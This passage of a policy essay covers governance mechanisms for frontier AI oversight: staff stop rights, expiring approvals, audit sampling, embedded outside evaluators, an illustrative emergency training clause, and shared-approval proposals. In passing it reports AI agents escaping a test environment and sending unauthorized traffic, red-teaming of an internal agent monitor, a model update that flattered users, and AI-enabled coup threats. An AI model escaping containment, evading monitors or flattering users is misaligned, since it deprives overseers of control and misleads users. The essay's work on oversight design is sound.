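Permission to stop can be much broader. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through a single contact person. Whoever halted it would have to justify the decision in writing within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. She acknowledges that someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but the short limit keeps the damage small. A bigger weakness is that people may not recognize a warning sign when they see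 it. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

### When decisions come too often

A reviewer that cannot examine every update can approve a class of updates in advance, but it needs to limit both the size of each update and the total change since the last full review. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, combined several changes that had each looked harmless.

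The approval also needs an expiry date. Britain has used a form of expiry for nuclear orders. The prime minister writes a letter telling a submarine commander what to do if nuclear war breaks out, and Feaver and Geers report that it normally stays locked in a safe and is destroyed at the end of a tour. A prime minister therefore has to reconsider the question and write a new letter for each tour.

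Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents, which can carry out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organizations had found unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a process for retiring them. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so these figures are rough at best.

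Expiry dates take less work than full reviews, but they still take some, and busy people may renew a permission without reading it. A permission can also lapse at a bad moment. The reviewer can reduce both problems by staggering the dates and asking for a short account of how the developer used the permission.

Finally, the reviewer should check some of the updates it exempted, choosing some at random and others because they look risky. A small random sample can easily miss mistakes. Suppose a developer makes 40 exempt updates in a year and 2 of them should have gone to full review. If the reviewer examines 8 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two is only about 36 percent. Examining 20 raises it to 76 percent, but that is half the work the reviewer wanted to avoid. A small sample is useful mainly as a deterrent, so finding a wrongly exempted update needs to have a consequence,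 such as suspending the whole exemption.

If even the important reviews pile up, the developer has to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They call unresolved findings that carry over into the next generation "review debt". A company would state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. They sensibly caution that a review's length doesn't show its quality, and that a company could make the figures look better by starting the clock late.

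Human oversight could take far more hours once AI does most of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that development at 30 times the present pace could require 30 times as many hours, or more. She proposes a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up the work. The limit would keep human review possible, but a company with close rivals may refuse to slow down alone.

### When a rival may get ahead

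A developer that says it has to hurry because of a rival should not be the only judge of that claim, because it has a lot to gain from believing it. Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. With so much money committed, an idle month is expensive whatever the rival is doing.

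Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to have a separate body track foreign progress, because the people building the models could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. This is a good rule, though an intelligence agency has interests of its own and may share the government's wish to win.

For private companies, the closest equivalent is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 METR had one person spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' escape. The two groups could not question the model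 involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

These evaluators examined the company that invited them, but checking a claim about competition also requires information about its competitors. An evaluator at Anthropic can find out whether Anthropic's safeguards are ready, but not whether OpenAI is two weeks from an equally powerful model. A group with access to several companies could answer the second question with a yes or no, without revealing anyone's designs. However, the companies would have to trust the group with commercial secrets, and it would still know nothing about a competitor in China.

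Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would take serious concerns to the company's board or a similar body, and eventually to the government if nobody else dealt with them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that staff have to spend time with the evaluators, which can slow other work. Evaluators may also see trade secrets by accident, and their findings may bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Companies can limit these problems by supervising visits, using standard contracts and agreeing on what the evaluators may publish.

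An examiner's independence also depends on who pays for the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all the companies pay into a common fund, so that no company pays its own examiner. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that Boeing inspected itself with the regulator's consent. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. They also want the outside supervisor to be able to stop a few listed actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size. As far as they could tell, no leading AI company had yet described an outsider with this power.

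### A model clause for an urgent training run

Suppose a contract requires a review board's approval before a developer starts any training run above a certain size, and an ordinary review takes 21 days. The contract could contain the following emergency clause, whose numbers are illustrative.

- The chief executive may request emergency permission in writing, stating what harm would come from waiting and what evidence supports this.
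- The board's chair has 12 hours to answer. The request then goes to a first deputy and, 12 hours later, to a second. The board chooses both.
- A yes lasts for 14 days at most. A no stands until the ordinary review is finished.
- If nobody answers within 72 hours, the developer may start the run. It must stop after seven days or 10 percent of the planned computation, whichever comes first. It may not use or share the resulting model, and it cannot get a second permission this way.
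- An assessor whom the developer does not pay reports on the evidence by the fifth day. If the assessor rejects it, any emergency permission ends within a day.
- Any employee on the project may halt the run for an hour. Only the board may extend the halt.
- The clause expires after a year unless the board and the developer both renew it.

In this hypothetical case, a developer hears that a foreign rival has almost finished a model that is very good at attacking power grids. The developer asks to begin a 60-day training run at once, to build a model that can find and repair the flaws such an attack would exploit. The table shows two versions of what happens to the request. In both, the assessor accepts the evidence and the ordinary review ends in approval.

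| Day | The first deputy approves | Nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chief executive files the request | The chief executive files the request |
| 1 | The deputy says yes and the run starts | The request reaches the second deputy |
| 3 | The run continues | The developer starts the limited run |
| 5 | The assessor accepts the evidence | The assessor accepts the evidence |
| 9 | The run continues | The run stops at 10 percent |
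| 15 | The permission lapses and the run stops | The run is still stopped |
| 21 | The board approves and the run resumes | The board approves and the run resumes |
| Finish | Day 67 | Day 75 |

Without the clause, the run would have started on day 21 and finished on day 81. The deputy's answer saves 14 days, and the limited permission saves 6. The developer therefore has a reason to seek an answer, which saves more time than silence does, and the board has a reason to give one, because the run will start without its consent if it ignores the request. If the assessor had rejected the evidence on day 5, the run would have stopped by day 6 and waited for the ordinary review.

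Letting silence count as a limited yes is the riskiest part. It is tolerable for a model trained from scratch, because early in training such a model is usually much weaker than the ones already in use. But a week of further training might be enough to add a dangerous skill to a model that is already powerful, so silence should mean no for those runs and for any release. The board should also set the 10 percent as a fixed amount of computation, or a developer could get more by announcing a bigger run.

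Some of these safeguards have a precedent in the draft nuclear authorization of February 1957. The President and the Bomb notes that the draft limited the scale of what a commander could do and required an immediate report. The main additions are the end date and the outside assessor, which Eisenhower's commanders did not have.

The clause does not establish whether the emergency is genuine. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the general point that rules move discretion to whoever defines and verifies the trigger, rather than removing it. Here much of it would move to the assessor, who would have five days to judge a rumor about a foreign laboratory. If the assessor cannot tell whether the emergency is genuine, the permission stays in place until it expires.

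### Proposals for shared approval in AI projects

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what should happen if the US government brought AGI development into one project, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bound the project. The project's staff would have to convince the board that it was safe to go on at several points:

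- before the main stage of training begins
- after that stage, before further training
- before anyone in the project uses the model
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each point, the board could let the project continue only by a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for less risky decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new testing method. This divides authority more carefully than most of the AI arrangements in the table, because it covers use inside the project and makes the riskiest steps the hardest to approve.

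The board would be more powerful than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can inspect the government's weapons facilities but cannot make the Energy Department follow its recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the closest comparison may be the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding safety rules and has the final say in licensing disputes. She would limit the AI board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she admits the line between them is not clear. Fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts even if nobody mentions it.

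She also acknowledges that following her rules would delay AGI, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Finding members would be difficult too, because many experts in machine learning know little about its catastrophic risks, and many of those who do might already work for the project.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, warns of a different danger, that a few people could use advanced AI to seize a country because they would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. The paper therefore proposes giving more people a say at every level. AI companies would have strong independent boards, and projects within them that use a lot of computing power would need more people to sign off. Contracts between companies and governments would let either side veto especially dangerous projects.

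Forethought thinks who the approvers are matters as much as how many there are. Two officials who owe their jobs to the president provide little protection against the president, and two executives who answer to one founder provide little protection against the founder. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have some protection against this problem, because she would model its appointments on bodies whose members need Senate confirmation.

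Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks contracts are harder to remove because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports this. Officials could not rewrite the contract by themselves, but they could punish the company and buy from its competitors, so a contractual veto offers little protection if other suppliers will not ask for the same one.

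Forethought also suggests that countries share decisions through agreements like the Quebec Agreement of 1943. That agreement is an awkward model because Britain lost its right to refuse within three years. It would be a better precedent if Britain had kept something the United States needed.

Forethought also warns that strict rules can make researchers less productive, and that a safeguard that gets in everyone's way gives a power-hungry leader an excuse to remove it. It recommends developing low-friction safeguards before anyone needs them. This fits the history of atomic custody, where much of the Pentagon's case rested on everyday friction.

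The two proposals conflict over centralization. A single national project could apply one set of rules without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. But Forethought thinks centralizing would make a coup easier, and would avoid it unless other risks made it necessary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint project of allied governments and private companies, concedes part of this. It estimates that the number of leading projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one, describes the result as more bureaucratic than a free market, and calls for oversight by Congress and the courts. With only one project, a bad decision by the approver would also affect all leading development at once.

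### When the second approver does harm

Requiring a second approver can cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. If approving a model that repairs security flaws takes a month, criminals have another month to exploit those flaws. The ban on Anthropic's models reportedly weakened the cyber defenses of American allies while it lasted. Such harms can be real even though people who want to act tend to exaggerate them.

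An approver can also be too timid. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Switzerland's financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023, and the regulator afterwards asked for stronger powers.

Capture is harder to see than delay. An approver may come to favor the people it supervises, especially if they fund it or might later hire its staff. A politician may also use the approver to reward friends and punish critics. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so a government veto over private developers protects against powerful developers by strengthening officials who may also be dangerous. The power to block a model is safer with a body that the president cannot dismiss at will and whose decisions can be appealed quickly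 in court.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge an approver's independence by counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. The number of models it has blocked is a poor guide, since a good approver might block nothing if developers fix problems before asking for approval. They also want independent observers to watch the approver test its power to stop a system, because nobody can be sure that an untested stop will work.

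Whether an approver's refusal should also expire depends on what the developer wants to do. If refusals lapse after 30 days unless the approver renews them with written reasons, it is harder to block a model through neglect or spite, but a developer could wait for an overworked reviewer to miss the date. A missed deadline can count as permission for a small, reversible update. A refusal to allow the publication of a powerful model's weights should stay in force until someone decides otherwise, and a developer that thinks the delay is unreasonable should be able to ask a court to order a decision.
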